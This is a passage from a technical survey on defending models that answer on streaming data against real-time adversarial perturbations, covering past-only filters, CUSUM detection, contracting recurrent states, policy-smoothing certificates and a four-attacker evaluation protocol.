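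## Which defences suit a model that answers while data are still arriving?

The defender of a live model faces much the same constraints as an online attacker, because later inputs are unknown and earlier answers cannot be withdrawn. This rules out methods that clean up a complete sequence before the model reads it. For example, *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect malware in logs of the system calls a program makes. Attackers disguise malware by inserting harmless calls, so the defence learns groups of calls that belong together, such as open, read and close for reading a file, and keeps only the groups it finds in the log. A monitor that has to decide right after "open" cannot know whether "read" and "close" will follow.

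Some cleaning methods also work with past data alone. The median of three consecutive readings removes a one-step spike, but centring it on the current reading requires the next one. Taking the median of the current reading and the two before it gives an answer at once, but a real jump then shows up one step late. The defender can also wait for more data. A steering model that waited for five later camera frames, 0.03 seconds apart, would react 0.15 seconds late, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 4.5 metres in that time.

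In 2022, Joe and colleagues left online defence as future work and called existing offline defences unsuitable for online tasks. But the two defences they cite are forms of adversarial training, which happens before the stream begins and can use complete sequences.

### Training against attackers that plan ahead

An adversarially trained model needs no extra data or time when it runs. In principle, training against offline attacks is enough, because a model that withstands every perturbation sequence an offline attacker can produce also withstands every sequence an online attacker can produce. But this training also prepares the model for attacks that nobody could carry out live, which may reduce its accuracy on clean data. Zhan and colleagues list this loss of accuracy and weak protection against new kinds of attack as drawbacks of adversarial training.

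Training against a forecasting attacker would be better targeted but would take much more computation. For a 50-step sequence and a lookahead of 10, Joe and colleagues' attack runs 100 PGD steps over 11 inputs at every time step. That requires 55,000 passes through the recurrent model for one training sequence, compared with 5,000 for 100 steps of offline PGD and 50 for ordinary training.

A learned attacker avoids this search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose learned attacker made simulated robots run backwards, also used such an attacker for training, alternately improving the attacker and the agent. Because the attacker is trained to reduce the reward of the whole run, the agent has to cope with planned sequences of perturbations as well as single ones. But the agent is trained only against the attackers that arise during this process, and a new one trained against the finished agent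 may find a weakness that the others missed. Tests with simple attacks cannot rule out such a weakness. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), for example, trains an LSTM forecaster on perturbed data but tests it only with FGSM and its iterative version.

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) studies a classifier that trains on each item once, as it arrives. As such a model keeps learning, adversarial examples made for a saved copy may no longer match its current weaknesses. The developer can recompute each example against the current model, but this takes time while data keep arriving.

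### Filters and detectors that use only past data

A filter that treats each frame separately can run live. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three such filters (JPEG compression, a median filter over neighbouring pixels, and added Gaussian noise) on four recurrent agents related to DreamerV3. The recovery score is the share of the lost reward that a filter restores, so 1 means full recovery, 0 means no help, and a negative score means the filter reduced the reward further.

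JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most performance when the attacker ignored them. Much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker included the filter in the gradient computation. Gaussian noise helped little in either case and sometimes did harm. Filtering helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate, which is still recognisable in a blurred image. It helped least when the agent had to balance a pole, possibly because the filters blurred the thin pole along with the adversarial perturbation.

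These filters have no memory, so they can miss an attack that builds up over many frames. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector keeps a running score, but its alarm comes late. With an allowance of 0.1 per step and a threshold of 0.3, a steady residual of 0.15 adds 0.05 to the score at each step and triggers the alarm at the seventh. If the model answers without waiting for the detector, it has acted on seven altered readings by then. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

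A learned detector's accuracy against attacks that ignore it is weak evidence of its accuracy against attacks designed to evade it. Sokerin and colleagues cite an earlier detector that treats attacked series as outliers and recognised FGSM and its iterative version, neither of which tries to avoid detection, with up to 97% accuracy. Their own attack also optimises against a trained detector, and they report that it balances damage and concealment better than the alternatives on six datasets and four types of model.

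### Limiting how long a disturbance lasts

A third approach is to make the model contracting, so that errors in its hidden state die out. Suppose at most a fraction $a$ of a difference in the hidden state survives each step, and an input change of size $\epsilon$ adds at most $c\epsilon$. The distance $r_t$ between the attacked and the clean hidden state then satisfies

$$r_{t+1}\le a\,r_t+c\,\epsilon.$$

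If $a$ is below 1, the distance never exceeds $c\epsilon/(1-a)$, which is $2c\epsilon$ for $a=0.5$ and $10c\epsilon$ for $a=0.9$. If $a$ is 1.1, the bound reaches $57c\epsilon$ after 20 steps and keeps growing, as in the networks that meet Deka and colleagues' divergence condition. The bound holds against every attacker, including a clairvoyant one.

The main objection is that the effect of genuine inputs also fades. With $a=0.5$, less than 1% of an input's effect on the hidden state can remain after seven steps. A hospital model whose predictions depend on a patient's condition many hours earlier needs $a$ close to 1, which makes the limit loose.

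A fixed-length input window limits how long an altered reading can directly affect predictions, however strongly the model amplifies the change while the reading is in the window. The forecaster in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), for example, makes each prediction from a fixed number of recent readings, which an attacker may have altered.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well recurrent agents recover between attacks. The table gives scores averaged over four agents and four tasks, where 1 would mean perfect performance at every perturbation size tested. The attack increases the mismatch between the state the agent predicts from memory and the state it infers from the current image.

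| Frames altered | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| First half | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| Second half | 0.804 | 0.931 |
| Every second frame | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.954 | 0.959 |

When the attacker altered only every fourth frame, the attack did little more damage than random noise, so three clean frames were usually enough for the agent to recover. Attacking the first half did more damage than attacking the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the hidden state, but an early error can also leave the agent in a bad physical position. A walking robot that falls early loses reward until it gets up, even if its memory is correct. Resetting the hidden state when the attack stops would help separate the two effects.

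A shorter memory may help even without a formal limit. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, a task in which one observation contains all the relevant information. An undefended agent that used the last five observations was much more vulnerable than one that used only the latest. The researchers suggest that having 20 inputs instead of 4 made the network easier to attack.

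### Why a guarantee for fixed perturbations can fail

A robustness certificate is a proven lower limit on performance under every attack of a given size. Some certificates cover each step separately, as in CARRL, a method described in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026). At each step, CARRL considers every possible true observation within $\epsilon$ of the received one and takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. The attacker's knowledge makes no difference, because the method covers every allowed perturbation at that step. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to the network's estimate of future reward, not the reward the agent actually collects. In a recurrent model, a per-step method would also have to cover every hidden state that earlier perturbations could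 have caused.

Certificates for the whole run often rely on randomness, so it matters what the attacker knows. A related defence, which has no certificate, keeps several randomised copies of a model so that an attacker does not know which one will answer. *MorphStrata* (2026) develops a version of this defence for forecasting models and tests it against FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD. However, an attacker who watches the outputs may be able to work out which copy is in use.

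Suppose a defender picks one of two copies at random when a stream begins, and the first output reveals which one. The defender also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the second reading. Copy A answers wrongly if the noisy reading is more than $1.28\sigma$ above the true value, and copy B answers wrongly if it is more than $1.28\sigma$ below. Without an attack, each copy is right 90% of the time.

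An attacker who decides in advance to raise the second reading by $\sigma$ reduces copy A's success to 61% but increases copy B's to 99%, so the average is 80%. No fixed perturbation of this size lowers the average further. An attacker who waits for the first output can raise the reading for copy A and lower it for copy B, reducing success to 61% for both. An 80% guarantee that holds for every fixed perturbation of this size would therefore fail against this attacker.

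### Policy smoothing

Kumar and colleagues prove a certificate that holds against attackers who adapt. In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation before choosing an action. This needs no later data and almost no computing time. The attacker's perturbations may depend on everything that has happened so far, including earlier noise, but not on noise still to come. Their total size must satisfy

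$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B.$$

Let $p$ be the probability of success without an attack, where success can mean any outcome of the run, such as a total reward of at least 100. Under attack, the theorem guarantees

$$\Pr[\text{success}]\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time without an attack still succeeds at least 91% of the time if $B=\sigma$, 63% if $B=2\sigma$ and 25% if $B=3\sigma$. In the example with two copies, the formula gives 61%, exactly what the adaptive attacker achieved.

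The same formula was already known for image classifiers, but its proof assumes that the attack shifts the noise distribution without changing its shape. An adaptive attacker's second perturbation can depend on the first noise value, which distorts the joint distribution. Kumar and colleagues therefore work backwards from the last step. Given all earlier events, the last perturbation is a fixed shift. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the length of the shift matters, and the attacker does at least as well by using that part of the budget one step earlier. Repeating the argument moves the whole budget to the first step, where there is no earlier noise to adapt to. They also construct a one-step game in which an attacker reaches the bound, so it cannot be improved without further assumptions.

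The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent or its environment works, so it also covers recurrent models. The proof allows the information available at the first step to include all future chance events in the environment, so the theorem holds even against an attacker who knows them, provided only that the defender's future noise stays secret.

To certify an average reward, Kumar and colleagues ran each smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes, estimated the probability of reaching each reward level, and applied the bound to every level. They tested the pole-balancing task, the video games Pong (limited to one round) and Freeway, and a task in which a car must climb a hill. In pole balancing and Pong, the smoothed agent's certified reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent actually earned under attack.

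The certificate failed for a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 points. An attacker who perturbs each of 21 rounds equally needs $\sqrt{21}$, or about 4.6, times the budget for one round. If $B = \sigma$ for one round, the guarantee for an outcome with a 99% chance falls from 91% to about 1%. The bound has to allow for games in which one early mistake ruins the rest of the game, whereas losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next.

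The budget is also small compared with the per-pixel limits that most image attacks use. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 of its range in 100 frames gives a total Euclidean norm of about 3.3. To cover that change with $B=\sigma$, the noise would need a standard deviation more than three times the difference between black and white, and the agent would see almost nothing.

Later work trains agents to improve their certified reward. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) note in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that this reward quickly drops to zero as the perturbation budget grows. Their method, which applies to agents that choose from a limited set of actions, trains the agent to keep a wide margin between its chosen action and the alternatives. They report up to twice the certified reward of earlier training methods.

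Li and colleagues train agents to avoid risk by penalising variation in the reward. This generally raised the certified reward, especially for large budgets, but too much caution lowered it again. The theorem suggests why steadier rewards help. An agent that always earns 100 has the same average reward as one that earns 0 or 200 with equal chance. But with $B=\sigma$ and no sampling error, the certified reward is 100 for the first agent and only about 32 for the second.

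### Testing with four attackers

Testing a defence only with offline attacks can overstate the danger from a real-time attacker, who has neither the future inputs nor the time that those attacks use. Testing only with greedy attacks can understate it, since the greedy attack fell well short of the clairvoyant one in Joe and colleagues' tests. The choice of attack can also change which defence looks better. Suppose a greedy attack succeeds 20% of the time against defence A, a forecasting attack 75% and a clairvoyant attack 80%, while the figures for defence B are 45%, 50% and 80%. A looks better under the greedy attack and the two look equal under the clairvoyant one, but B protects better against the forecasting attack, which is the strongest of the three that a real attacker could carry out.

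A more informative test runs four attacks on the same defended model:

| Attack | Data available | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Recordings made before the test | Any amount in advance, none during the stream |
| Greedy | Current input and hidden state | Until the next input is due |
| Forecasting | The same, plus past inputs and a forecasting model | Until the next input is due, including the forecast |
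| Clairvoyant | The whole stream | The same per input, then a second run without a limit |

All four attacks have the same goal and perturbation limit, may alter the same steps, and are designed with knowledge of how the defence works. If a live attack misses its deadline, the model receives the clean input. The first clairvoyant run shows how much seeing future inputs helps an attacker with equal computing time, and the second shows whether a lack of time limited the attack. If the attacker uses a loudspeaker, the greedy and forecasting attacks must also work with the same delay and without the current input.

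Joe and colleagues' forecasting attack, for example, was too slow for driving video and could fail under such a deadline. The tester should therefore also report its score without the deadline, because a faster computer could make the attack quick enough. Poor forecasts are also weak protection. When Joe and colleagues mixed 40% random noise into each predicted input, the attack's success rate on the hospital data fell only from 85% to 80%, still above the greedy attack's 52%. The forecasting attack became weaker than the greedy one only on the data used to identify people by their movements, where the rates were 25% and 28%.

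Keeping the model's weights secret helps more, but not reliably. Attackers who knew the architecture but not the weights kept an average of 63% of their success on the classification tasks and 88% on the hospital data. The tester should also state how much past data the attacker can store, since the attacker that Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe keeps only a short buffer.

The attack's objective also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested 80 pairs of agents and tasks. Lowering the agent's estimate of future reward did the most damage in 32 pairs, making its actions more random did the most in 28, and changing its actions directly did the most in only 12. Testing only the last objective would have missed the strongest attack in most pairs.

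Defences that use random noise are harder to test, because the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for many noise values. Kumar and colleagues averaged over 128 noise samples in their attack on smoothed agents, and the agents still did much better than the certificate guaranteed. Either the attack was weak or the certificate was loose. The true worst case lies between the certified reward and the reward under the strongest attack found, so a test of a certified defence should report both.
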